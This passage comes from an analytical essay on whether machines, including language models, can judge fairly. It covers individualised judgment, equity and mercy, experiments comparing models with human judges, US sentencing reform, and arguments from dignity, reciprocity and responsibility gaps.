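The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson objects that this account turns a complaint about how one person relates to another into a general duty to be careful with evidence. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), he argues that decision-makers must respect a person's autonomy, which still allows them to generalise. His later article, *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, explains that respecting her autonomy means taking due account of what her "self-defining choices" reveal about her. By that standard, a bail program has better grounds for counting a defendant's missed court dates than his age, which he did not choose. Munch and Knudsen reply that jailing someone wrongfully violates his autonomy without necessarily ignoring his individuality, so respecting autonomy cannot be the same as treating someone as an individual. They suggest that treating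 people as agents, who act on their own beliefs, desires and intentions, is what matters. Someone who judges a person by a social category alone learns nothing about that person's beliefs, desires or intentions.

None of these accounts requires the decision-maker to be human, since officials and programs can both rely on the right or the wrong evidence. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, however, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, by which he means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Human judges do not meet this ideal either if it is taken strictly. Precedent obliges them to compare cases, and a judge who takes a witness's hesitation as a sign of lying is generalising from other witnesses.

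Huq gives a similar reply. A machine need not work only from statistics, and there is no guarantee that a person will look at the individual. A young woman who tells an employer not to assume that she will leave to raise children has a fair complaint, but *Differences That Make a Difference* points out that such profiling is a universal feature of human thinking. It is also often harmless. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) describes a lost five-year-old who asks a stranger for help because the stranger is wearing what looks like a shop uniform. The child judges the stranger purely as a member of a group and wrongs nobody. Fairness can even require treating people as numbers. Beeghly grades essays under labels such as "Student 61", because a marker who doesn't know whose essay it is cannot favour the students she likes.

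Huq makes one partial exception, for decisions that blame people for what they have done. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes it is blue now because it usually is, while a friend walking past believes it because she sees it. Only the friend would have noticed if the screen had been red. Evidence about a group is like the owner's belief, because it would support the same conclusion whatever the person had done. Huq argues that this is acceptable in a forecast, but that punishment based on such evidence cannot deter anyone, since behaving well makes no difference to the result.

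Huq then plays down the exception, arguing that deterrence is the state's concern, not the individual's. But a person also has a strong interest in being able to stay out of prison by obeying the law, and she would lose that ability if she could be convicted because most people like her are guilty. Bail is harder to classify than Huq allows, because the decision rests on a forecast but can jail someone. A defendant jailed largely for being 19 could have done nothing to avoid it, unlike one jailed for missing court dates.

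### The fact nobody recorded

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a rare but decisive fact. A formula that is usually right about a man predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula.

A bail file might show that a defendant missed three court dates in one month but not that he was in a coma all month. The New York program would rate him a serious risk. Adding a box for comas to the form would not help much, because if one defendant in 100,000 had missed court for this reason, half a million records would contain only about five such people, too few for a program to learn how they behave. A clerk who heard about the coma could tell without statistics that the absences were not a sign of unreliability.

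A language model does not need them either, because it can connect a hospital letter with a missed hearing, as the clerk can. It can still miss the fact if the letter never reached the file or if someone shortened the file first. The experiments on the war crimes appeal give some evidence of the second danger. GPT-4o could read only a limited amount of text, so Posner and Saran gave it summaries of some documents. They later ran the appeal on other models, some of which could read everything. None of the seven set-ups that relied on summaries reacted to how sympathetic the defendant was. Of the eight that read the full file, three favoured the sympathetic defendant and one favoured the unsympathetic one. Posner and Saran suspect that the summaries had removed the subtle details that mattered. The comparison is rough, since the two groups contained different models. If they are right, though,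 whoever prepares the summary decides which unusual facts the model can consider. The same result shows a drawback of reading everything, because the details that reached these models were legally irrelevant.

Meehl warned that experts who are allowed to overrule a formula whenever a case seems special will do so far too often. The bail judges whose extra impressions made their predictions worse are an example. A remedy has to take account of rare but important facts without giving weight to every hunch. An office could ask each applicant whether anything important is missing from the file, have someone verify the answer, and decide again.

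Huq is less sympathetic to the demand for a second look. He thinks that Catherine Taylor, whom a background check flagged by mistake, was not necessarily wronged by the error alone. Criminal courts knowingly accept some wrongful convictions by requiring proof only beyond reasonable doubt, so he would ask whether the system as a whole was flawed. But the comparison with a criminal trial works against him, because a court that convicts an innocent person has at least let her present her evidence. A system that gave Taylor no chance to say that she was someone else was flawed for that reason.

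### Rules that are too harsh

A machine may have every fact and still apply a rule that produces an unjust result. Aristotle explained in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that this happens even under good laws, because a law has to be written in general terms and some cases will not fit any general statement. Equity means correcting the law in such cases by deciding as the legislator would have done if he had been present. Aristotle compared it to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone. In the *Rhetoric*, he gives the example of a law that punishes wounding with an iron instrument. A man who hits someone while wearing an iron ring has broken this law as written, though plainly nobody meant it to cover rings.

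People in England could once turn to a separate court of equity, run by the Lord Chancellor, when the ordinary courts' rules failed them. In the seventeenth century the lawyer John Selden complained about the noise in its decisions, which he said varied with the Chancellor's conscience, as if the standard foot were the length of the Chancellor's own. The court responded by following its own precedents, and over the next two centuries equity became another body of rules.

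Mercy differs from equity. A judge who applies equity thinks the rule was never meant for this case, whereas a merciful judge may agree that the rule fits and the offender deserves the penalty, and still impose a lighter one. In the ring case, a machine could in principle work out what the legislator wanted, but mercy cannot be derived from the rule's purpose.

Human judges do not always have the power to set a rule aside. In 2004 the American judge Paul Cassell sentenced Weldon Angelos, a 24-year-old who had sold marijuana while carrying a gun, to 55 years in prison. Congress had fixed the minimum, so Cassell imposed the sentence, called it "unjust, cruel, and even irrational", and asked the president to shorten it. Cassell saw everything unusual about the case but had no legal authority to depart from the rule. A legislature can give or withhold that authority whether the judge is a person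 or a machine.

The law professors Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman expect machines to make such authority rarer. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019) contrasts "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, with "codified justice", which relies more on standard procedures than on discretion. Most legal systems mix the two. Machines are good at codified justice and make it cheap, so courts will use more of it, and the article predicts that lawyers and the public will then value it more. A review in Jotwell, where law professors discuss new scholarship, gives football as an example. Video evidence usually settles whether the ball crossed the line, but referees use it only as advice on penalties and sendings-off, which they have traditionally judged by fairness as well as by the rule. Each replay may make viewers a little less willing to accept a call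 that was fair but technically wrong.

Re and Solow-Niederman consider several responses, including writing equitable exceptions into the software and dividing the work between machines and people. They think the most promising response is for governments to do more to shape the market for AI judging. Their prediction about values is plausible, but people who lose to a rigid system may instead want discretion back. Students and parents demanded it after the exam results of 2020.

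### Law or justice, but not both

An office can tell a language model to be just, but the model may then neglect the law. In Katz and Zamir's experiments, models told to do justice disregarded the legal rules, and models told to follow the law largely ignored justice. The human participants, both laypeople and professionals, balanced the two. Asking a model to consider its sympathy for the parties, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making its own, made it somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

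The same gap appears when nobody has asked for a ruling. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, which describes Katz's research, reports that people sometimes give up rights under a contract, or even share the loss, when the other side is in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally correct.

GPT-4.1, a model of the same generation, was less rigid, and in the war crimes appeal it came closer to the judges than to the law students. That result makes it hard to accept the conclusion of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that judging may need a form of judgment which AI "by its nature" cannot replicate. A more lasting difficulty is deciding how much injustice justifies departing from the law. A judge can settle this case by case without stating a threshold. An office that instructs a machine must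 either state the threshold in advance, which creates another rule, or leave it to the model without knowing what threshold the model will apply.

### Is following the rule a fault?

Eric Posner's experiments found that models follow the law better than judges do, but he does not think this makes the models better judges. He and Saran argue that judges who depart from a rule to avoid a bad outcome keep the law acceptable to the public and help it develop. Huq also sees some value in human discretion because it allows the law to change over time and stops legislators from controlling every outcome, although he adds that other institutions can do the same.

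Posner and Saran's main evidence is that the models decided like law students. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Few people would, but it does not follow that students are worse at everything judges do. Medical students may follow hand-washing rules more strictly than senior surgeons, and that would not make hand-washing a mistake. Judges can learn from experience when a rule should give way, but they can also learn that nobody will check whether they followed it.

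The details of the two experiments help to tell these apart. In the war crimes appeal, the sympathetic defendant was a Croat who regretted the violence and had joined a reconciliation commission after the war, and the unsympathetic one was a Serb who mocked the tribunal. The legal question was whether helping an army that commits crimes is enough for guilt, or whether the help must be directed at the crimes. Remorse after the war has no bearing on that question, though it could properly affect the sentence. Some judges may also have been reacting to the defendants' nationalities. For both reasons, it is hard to find wisdom in the judges' response to the two men.

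The road accident, described in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), is a better case for Posner. The plaintiff's damages for pain and suffering were $750,000, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. Many judges avoided the cap, and did so about equally for sympathetic and unsympathetic plaintiffs, which suggests that they objected to the cap itself. South Dakota's open-ended standard may even have allowed them to avoid it, since courts there can consider which state has the better law. In 2019, after the judges had taken part in the study, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it infringed the right to a jury trial.

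The judges, however, were disagreeing with the law rather than applying equity in Aristotle's sense. A legislature that caps damages for pain means to limit what badly injured people receive, so it had foreseen cases like this one. A defendant who had to pay an extra $500,000, with about half of the full award coming from his own pocket, could fairly ask who had given the judges the power to depart from a fixed rule.

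### When one defendant's mercy is another's noise

Judges sympathize more easily with some people than with others, and the person who benefits may not be the one who most deserves it. Huq warns that giving officials wider discretion to act on empathy also gives them more room to act on prejudice, which is harder to correct than a flaw in a shared program.

A useful test is whether the judge would grant the same departure in every like case. A judge who would spare any first offender who is the only carer of a small child is applying a principle she can state, but if she spares only the mother who reminds her of her daughter, other mothers have grounds for complaint. Like cases are those that are alike in what ought to matter. *What's Wrong with Sentencing Equality?* argues that cases which are identical in law may differ in blameworthiness, so treating them differently can be a way of treating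 people equally. By the same reasoning, two offenders who differ only in race or in how well they speak are like cases, and a judge who is reliably kinder to one race fails the test however consistent she is.

Courts could apply the test by giving judges invented files that differ only in irrelevant details. But two judges could both pass while following different principles, one always sparing carers and the other never doing so. A carer's sentence would then depend on which judge heard the case. To remove that variation, the court as a whole would have to adopt one principle or the other.

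Mercy that fails the test is not necessarily worse than no mercy. Suppose the rule requires a 10-year sentence, and judges reduce it to 4 years for half of a group of equally deserving offenders, chosen by luck.

| Correct sentence | Error if everyone gets 10 | Error if half get 4 | Error if everyone gets 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 36 | 18 | 0 |
| 7 years | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 years | 0 | 18 | 36 |

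The errors are mean squared errors, as before. If the rule is much too harsh, uneven mercy halves the error, so a machine that applied the rule to everyone would be perfectly consistent but less accurate. Giving all of these offenders the shorter sentence would be better still. A departure that passes the test can become an exception to the rule, and then a machine can apply it too. The remaining cases are those where nobody is prepared to extend the same mercy to the next person in the same position. A judge who shows such mercy is giving away something that belongs to the public, and an offender who doesn't receive it stays in prison. This weakens its defenders' argument that mercy is a gift, and that nobody complains of injustice when a friend gives a present to someone else.

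### What happened when America narrowed discretion

The United States tried to reduce this unevenness without machines. From November 1987, federal judges had to follow Sentencing Guidelines built around a grid of 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal record. A first offender at level 20, for example, faced 33 to 41 months in prison. Judges could depart from the range only for circumstances the Guidelines did not adequately cover, and the Guidelines described age, education and family ties as "not ordinarily relevant". The Jotwell review describes the Guidelines as an earlier form of codified justice.

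Judges' sentencing became more alike under the Guidelines, though by less than reformers had hoped. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) estimated that the difference in average sentence between two typical judges with comparable cases fell from about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months, just before the Guidelines to about 11 per cent, or 3.9 months, in the first years afterwards. These figures measure only level noise, the variation in judges' average severity. Partridge and Eldridge had found that judges disagreed mostly in how they ranked particular cases, so the total effect could have been larger or smaller.

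Sentences also became much longer, partly because Congress abolished parole and added mandatory minimums. According to the Sentencing Commission, which wrote the Guidelines, offenders sentenced in 2002 could expect to serve about twice as long as those sentenced in 1984. If the earlier terms were roughly right, the reforms added more error than they removed.

Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, objected that the Guidelines required long imprisonment and left judges too little freedom to consider each defendant's circumstances, as *A Judge's Attempt at Sentencing Consistency After Booker* recounts. For a time he refused to hear some drug cases. Other critics complained that discretion had only moved to prosecutors, who, unlike judges, make their decisions in private. By choosing the charge, a prosecutor could also choose the row of the sentencing grid.

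The Supreme Court gave judges some discretion in *Koon v. United States* (1996), which FindLaw's *Why the Pending Bill That Would Limit Federal Judges Sentencing Discretion* calls a "safety valve" for unusual cases. In that case, the discretion benefited police officers convicted over the beating of Rodney King, a Black motorist. Their judge had sentenced them to 30 months, although the sentencing range started at 70. Letting judges show mercy means accepting that they will sometimes show it to defendants like these officers.

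*United States v. Booker* ended the mandatory system in January 2005. The jury's findings allowed a maximum sentence of under 22 years for Freddie Booker, but the judge found that he had possessed more cocaine and sentenced him to 30. The Court based its decision on Booker's right to a jury trial, not on mercy, and made the Guidelines advisory as a remedy. Judges still had to calculate the range, but they could then depart from it.

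Differences between judges grew again after *Booker* made the Guidelines advisory. Crystal Yang, a Harvard law professor, linked more than 600,000 defendants to their judges and found in 2014 that disparities between judges had doubled since the change. Judges appointed after *Booker* kept less closely to the ranges than those who had worked under the mandatory system. In 2019 the Sentencing Commission reported that in most of the 30 cities it studied, a defendant's sentence increasingly depended on which judge in the courthouse heard the case. The disparities that TRAC found from 2007 to 2011 also date from this period.

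These studies measure how far judges differ, and cannot show how much of the difference came from better attention to individual defendants. Some of it must have, if the critics were right that the mandatory ranges were often unjust. But such attention does not explain why similar defendants in the same courthouse fared differently with different judges. Separating the two causes would require each judge's reasons for departing and a record of later cases in which the same reasons applied. Weinstein came close to providing this. After *Booker* he published hundreds of opinions explaining his sentences, so that a defendant could look up what he had done for someone in the same position and ask for the same.

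## Dignity, reciprocity and responsibility

In principle, a machine could study Weinstein's opinions and give each new defendant the sentence he gave the last defendant in the same position. Some people would object to that machine even if they thought all its sentences were correct. They might say that it is insulting to be sent to prison by a machine that cannot understand what prison is, or that only someone who could be put on trial may judge others. Or they might want a person to be responsible when a decision does harm. If any of these objections is sound, people are owed more than accuracy.

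### A weapon that cannot value a life

The dignity argument is best known from the debate about autonomous weapons. Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, wrote in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore have no power over life and death. He accepted that such weapons might save lives overall, and that they would not kill out of revenge or panic as soldiers sometimes do. But he argued that if letting a machine decide whom to kill is inherently wrong, it remains wrong however competent the machine is.

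In later papers, Heyns argued that an autonomous weapon violates the dignity of the man it kills, even if a soldier could lawfully have killed him. A soldier about to fire can consider what the life in front of her is worth. The weapon compares its sensor readings with a stored description of a target and fires if they match. It treats the man only as data, and it has no humanity he could appeal to.

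In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire because, he wrote, such a man is "visibly a fellow-creature". The laws of war allowed the shot, and an autonomous weapon would presumably have taken it.

Most killing in modern war leaves no room for such moments. An artillery crew fires at a map reference 20 kilometres away and may never learn who was there. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objected in 2016 that it makes no difference to the victims of a bombing whether the aircraft had a crew. Heyns could answer that the gunners at least know they may be killing someone, but the officer who switches on an autonomous weapon knows this too. If dignity requires the attacker to think about the particular person, it rules out most shells and bombs as well. The officer does meet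 the weaker requirement that someone accept that people will die. Amanda Sharkey, a robotics researcher, reviewed these arguments in 2019 and advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

### Indignity in courts and offices

The argument suits courts better than battlefields, because a judge usually sees the defendant and has time to think. Officials often have neither advantage. An official who signs 400 refusals a day can understand what each one means to a family, but she doesn't think about it in the 72 seconds she spends on each. If dignity requires actual attention, she fails the applicants as badly as a machine would. Requiring only that the decision-maker be capable of attention does not help these applicants.

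An indifferent official may insult an applicant even more than a machine does, because she could have listened and didn't, which treats the applicant as not worth hearing. A machine can't show that contempt, but the people who install it can. If an immigration office interviews wealthy investors in person and leaves refugees to a program, the refugees could fairly complain that the office thinks less of them, even if the program makes fewer mistakes than the interviewers. They would have much less to complain about if the program decided everyone's case.

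Wrong decisions are degrading too. A harmless defendant may be searched, sleep in a crowded cell and have to explain the absence to an employer, all because a strict judge was working that day. In the New York simulation, the bail program could have sent home 111 more of every 1,000 defendants without increasing missed court dates. Someone who prefers judges for the sake of dignity has to believe that sparing 1,000 people a machine's decision matters more than sparing 111 people jail. If each person counts equally, that is true only when jail is less than nine times as bad as a machine's decision.

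A defender of dignity may refuse to count in this way and hold that the state must never violate anyone's dignity, whatever the benefits. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the state itself locks up the 111 people and can't describe their detention as a misfortune it merely failed to prevent.

The objection is more persuasive for decisions that condemn. A court that convicts someone of assault blames that person on the community's behalf, which a bail order does not. It is doubtful whether a machine can blame anyone. It could accurately report that the defendant broke the law, but the report would lack the moral criticism that a conviction is supposed to express. This is some reason to keep people in charge of guilty verdicts, even if machines make the forecasts.

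### Could the judge stand in the dock?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judgment on grounds that would hold even if machines made no mistakes. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be subject to decisions of the same kind, so that the judge and the judged could in principle change places. The criminal jury is their main example. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that a jury might one day try her, which gives judging a "there but for the grace of god" quality. By serving, she also takes part in a community that governs itself. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants, because a machine that judges people does not currently risk being tried itself.

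In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that this reason would hold even if machines produced better results by every measure. They connect it to mercy, which they think people can show because they might need it themselves. They also think mercy cannot be automated.

Many judges will never face the charges they hear. A rich judge, for example, is very unlikely to claim a housing benefit, let alone fraudulently. A Jotwell review of the 2019 article suggests a way round this by describing the requirement as one of eligibility, meaning that those who dispense justice must be eligible to be subject to the same laws. The rich judge meets this requirement because the law against benefit fraud applies to her too.

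Some human judges cannot face the kind of decision they make. American immigration judges are citizens, and the United States neither deports its citizens nor grants them asylum. An adult judge in a youth court cannot stand trial as a 15-year-old. Few people would conclude for that reason that nobody may decide these cases.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that the immigration judge might have been born in the applicant's country, or might someday need refuge abroad. Role reversal then depends on the judge's imagination instead of her legal position, and imagination is an unreliable safeguard. Every immigration judge in Miami could have imagined being a Colombian refugee, yet one refused nearly all Colombian applicants and another accepted most of them.

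In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) treats role reversal as a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, and argues that a legal system with machine judges might achieve those ends in another way. One plausible end is to prevent a ruling class from judging everyone else without being judged itself. A machine belongs to no class, but the people who control it might exempt themselves. A legislature could guard against this by requiring the same system to decide the cases of legislators and of the owners of the company that controls it.

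That safeguard would not reproduce the juror's fellow feeling. If fellow feeling matters because it makes verdicts fairer or more merciful, courts can compare jurors' verdicts with a machine's. If it matters whatever the verdict, the argument rests on a moral intuition that a defendant facing a wrongful conviction may not share.

Taken literally, the role-reversal argument also applies to parking fines issued by camera, because a camera can't be fined. Most people would probably find that absurd. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, describes waiting months to contest a traffic ticket and says a "judge-bot" with an immediate ruling would have been acceptable. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend human judgment only in certain areas, and there is a principled way to exclude fines. The members of parliament who set the fine made the real choice, and they also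 park cars, so they can be fined themselves. When a judge picks a sentence from a wide range, the judge makes the choice and so should be the one exposed to such a sentence. But if the exclusion depends on who made the choice, role reversal is no objection to a machine that imposes a severe sentence fixed by statute, such as the 55 years that Weldon Angelos received.

### Answering to a fellow citizen

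The Oxford philosopher Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, bases reciprocity on a shared ability instead of a shared risk. People can step back from their wishes and habits, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and decide. He calls this ability rational autonomy and considers it a vital part of human dignity. The rule of law respects it by letting people learn the rules in advance and plan around them. A judge uses the same ability when she applies those rules. She commits herself to the law and to her ruling, so she can answer for the ruling to the person who loses.

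Tasioulas thinks this has value even for someone who is sure the ruling is wrong, which may be why people want a court hearing even when they expect to lose. When he introduced a lecture by Sunstein at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, he asked whether letting machines make tough decisions would also undermine solidarity between citizens.

Tasioulas argues that how people reach a decision can matter as well as the result. His example is that we have reason to choose our own life partners, even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better. The example works because the choice belongs to the person whose life it is. A litigant doesn't get to decide her own case, whether a judge or a machine decides it. So the example shows that procedure can matter, but not that a stranger's decision is better than a program's.

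Critics will say that Tasioulas compares machines with ideal judges. He replies that human courts could at least achieve these ideals, which gives people something to hope for. That hope does little for an applicant whose file gets 72 seconds, but an office that took the reply seriously could give its officials more time. It could find the time by letting a program grant the straightforward claims and having officials meet the people the program would refuse. With the program's help, more applicants would have a real exchange with another person than do now.

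Tasioulas's account of what machines lack is less certain. He draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's picture of a machine that pursues a fixed goal, such as making paper clips, even if this harms people. Language models don't fit this picture well, since they can set out the considerations on both sides of a case and revise a conclusion. But writing "I take responsibility" doesn't make a model answerable to anyone, and Tasioulas's argument depends only on that lack of answerability. He accepts that answerability and reciprocity may sometimes matter less than greater accuracy, and wants each proposal judged separately.

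### How fair people find machine judges

If people feel the loss that Tasioulas describes, experiments should be able to detect it. In September 2020, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, gave 1,710 Americans a short story about John, who seeks a refund for a $2,500 camera, asks for bail, or awaits sentencing for manslaughter, depending on the version. He loses in all three. They randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. They described both the people and the algorithms as highly competent.

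On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human one. That is about a quarter of the standard deviation of the ratings, so the two sets of answers overlapped a great deal. A hearing added 0.30 points on average, and understandable reasoning added 0.31. The averages implied by the researchers' regressions were:

| Procedure | Human decides | Algorithm decides |
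|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.21 | 3.91 |
| Hearing | 4.68 | 4.04 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 4.35 | 3.76 |
| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.54 | 4.19 |

A hearing seemed to help more when a person was listening, adding 0.47 points compared with 0.13 for the algorithm. Tasioulas would predict this, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Together, a hearing and understandable reasoning might make an algorithm seem about as fair as a person who offers neither, but a human court that offered both would still seem fairer.

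Other results fit the philosophical arguments less well. The gap was 0.35 points for the camera refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for manslaughter, and the differences between these gaps were too small to distinguish from chance. If people objected to machines mainly because a machine cannot grasp what is at stake, they should mind a machine deciding about prison much more than one deciding about a refund. Chen and colleagues also found that the gap had more to do with beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than with doubts about whether the judge understood John. Some participants apparently doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though it had been described to them as accurate.

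The preference for humans also appears outside courts. For *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach asked 4,250 people about decisions on where to settle refugees, which children get daycare places and whom a university admits. Participants rated automated decisions less fair than human ones in all three settings, but reasons tailored to the individual made decisions seem fairer. An earlier study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, *Fair governance with humans and machines*, found that beliefs about accuracy partly explained such differences in perceived fairness.

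Many people seem content for machines to help make decisions if a person stays involved. In an online experiment reported in 2026, 264 participants judged a legal decision less fair when they believed an AI had made it, but they rated a joint decision by a human and an AI much like a human one. In a survey of 2,246 Kenyans, *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* found that respondents considered a court ruling no less legitimate when the judge had relied on a computer's legal research than on a human researcher's. Participants in both studies could not tell how carefully the person had checked the machine's work, so a court could win public approval even if its human reviewer approved everything without checking it.

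### Preferences that change

A preference for human judges can matter because of its effects, even if it rests on a mistake. People obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so a court that most of the public distrusted might work badly even if its decisions were accurate. This is a reason to introduce machines gradually, but it no longer applies if people come to trust them.

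Tasioulas gives the preference more weight because he sees it as a sign of something valuable. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders prefer a human judge even when they know the judge might make more errors. Unlike most survey answers, this preference does not depend on thinking that machines are inaccurate. But some of a judge's errors favour the offender, and an offender who expects a severe sentence may prefer a human judge because an error could reduce it. People who break rules also don't always prefer a human. In one laboratory experiment, people who had seriously broken the rules of a game preferred an algorithm to decide the punishment when its severity was uncertain.

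Preferences also depend on which human judges people expect to face. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng that found a general aversion to AI judges. Racial and ethnic minorities were more approving than the majority, possibly because they trust human judges less. If so, a court that kept human judges because the public prefers them would be following the wishes of the people who have least to fear from those judges.

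There is little evidence on whether experience changes these attitudes. In *From the Black Box to the Glass Box*, a master's thesis about workplace decisions, Jung found that participants with more experience of ChatGPT rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones. The result was exploratory, and people who already trust AI probably use ChatGPT more.

If attitudes do change, the reason matters. Someone who stops objecting after learning that a machine makes fewer mistakes was objecting to mistakes, and that objection has been answered. But people may also stop objecting because they have gone ten years without meeting an official and have forgotten what a hearing was like. In that case, their acceptance is no better evidence of what people are owed than their earlier objection was. A useful study would let people experience both procedures with the same outcome and error rate, then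 ask them again after several months.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose a benefits office uses a program that has learned from past cases to detect fraud. It passes every test, but it has also learned to treat an irregular rent record as a warning sign. It stops the payments of an honest woman whose landlord collects the rent whenever he happens to be in town, and she loses her flat. The argument that nobody is responsible goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who described the responsibility gap in 2004. It has three premises:

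1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it.
2. Neither the makers nor the users of a machine that learns from experience can fully foresee or control what it does.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.

If these claims are true, there will be harms for which no one is responsible. Matthias thought that society has to accept this or do without such machines. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes. Because the programmer and the commander cannot control what the weapon chooses, and nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon, he concluded that armies should not use it.

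The second premise confuses foreseeing a particular mistake with foreseeing that some mistakes will happen. Nobody at the office could have predicted that the program would cut off this particular woman. But if tests showed that one stopped payment in a hundred is a mistake, the managers knew that they would cut off some honest people, and they chose to go ahead. Owners of trained animals are in a similar position. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reports that several philosophers use this comparison to trace responsibility back to people, and that Sven Nyholm compares users of machines with supervisors who answer for their staff.

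Daniel Tigard argues that there is no responsibility gap. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then it was a mistake to demand that someone be responsible, as it would be after an earthquake. The comparison is a little too convenient, because people choose to install a program, for reasons such as saving on staff. But that difference helps Tigard's conclusion, since it means we can ask someone about the decision to install it. Peter Königs (2022) challenges those who worry about gaps to explain exactly when they occur and why they would be so bad.

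A real gap in responsibility could remain if the makers and the office took every reasonable precaution and an unexpected kind of error still did harm. Human courts produce similar gaps. When one judge would give an extortionist 3 years and another would give 20, both may be deciding carefully and within the law. The defendant who gets 20 suffers from the difference, but nobody chose it or is to blame for it.

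### Paying, deserving blame and answering

The woman who lost her flat may want money, someone to take the blame, or someone to tell her what happened and put it right, and each of these requires something different.

| What she wants | What it requires | Must a person have decided her case? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Someone with money and a duty to pay | No |
| Blame | Someone who acted badly and could have done otherwise | No, a careless designer or manager will do |
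| An answer | Someone who can look into her case, explain it and correct it | Only if the answer must come from whoever made the decision |

A legislature can secure compensation by making the office liable for its program's mistakes even when no one was at fault, or by setting up an insurance fund. Having a human decide may make compensation less likely. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, without a hearing or a lawyer for the girl, who thought she was having her appendix out. The daughter learned the truth after she married, and then sued him. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that judges are immune from such claims for their judicial acts, so she could not recover anything from Stump even though she knew he had made the decision.

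A person must be at fault to deserve blame, but need not have decided the case. Managers who ignored a hundred complaints about rent records deserve more blame than an official who once misread a file. If nobody did anything wrong, it would be unfair to blame someone just because the victim wants someone to blame.

Only the demand for an answer may require a human decision-maker. Tasioulas says machines lack a certain kind of responsibility. A designer answers for the system to everyone it affects, which is a diffuse and distant responsibility, whereas a judge answers to a particular litigant for a particular ruling. The distinction is real, but an office can provide much of this answerability afterwards. An official who studies the woman's file, meets her, and either restores the payments or confirms the refusal in her own name has made a decision about the case and can answer for it. But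 this comes only after the damage is done. A judge's answerability is also limited, since losing parties normally cannot question her.

### Should some choices have no one to blame?

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome, those that arise in tragic choices, where two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it has a duty to save both, so she will fail one of them whichever she chooses.

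Danaher explains this with a comparison by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone who thinks he got married on a Friday drops that belief when he learns that the date was a Saturday. But someone who wants both a holiday in Aruba and a summer in New York may still regret missing New York after choosing Aruba. Moral conflicts are like the second case, because a person who meets one obligation may still regret failing to meet the other.

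People cope with choices that have no right answer by persuading themselves that there was no conflict, by handing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Living with the guilt encourages others to punish people for such choices, though it sounds the most admirable of the three. Handing the choice to another person only moves the burden, as the distress of social media moderators shows. Machines feel no distress, at least at present, so Danaher argues that nobody has to carry the burden if we give the choice to a machine and also stop looking for a person to blame.

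A lottery could do the same for the two patients if their claims were exactly equal. The result would vary by chance, but this variation would not be noise, because people have chosen it. Danaher accepts this and sees a role for machines where the claims are unequal and numerous, as when a health service divides its budget between hospitals. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that managers who hand such a choice to a machine remain as responsible as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that choosing an arbitrator is different from making the award, and that it was unfair to hold anyone responsible for a tragic outcome in the first place.

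Few of the decisions that governments want to automate are tragic in this sense. A benefits office, for example, owes an honest claimant her benefit and has no competing duty to refuse her. But organisations will be tempted to describe ordinary mistakes as hard choices that a machine had to make. Danaher acknowledges this danger and wants open discussion beforehand of whether a choice really is tragic.

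Danaher undermines this safeguard when he answers another objection, which is that a programmer has to state how much one value counts against another, so a machine may make the tragedy more obvious instead of hiding it. He responds that designers can sometimes make a system deliberately vague about its trade-offs. But this vagueness would make it hard for anyone to check whether the system was making the kind of choice that the public had agreed to hand over, and hard for the people affected to get the explanation that European law entitles them to.

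His argument is also about blame and doesn't address the other things victims want. The family of the patient who died may agree that nobody did wrong and still want to sit down with someone who knows what happened. A hospital can spare its doctors the blame and still have a person, rather than a machine, talk to the family.

### Blame without control

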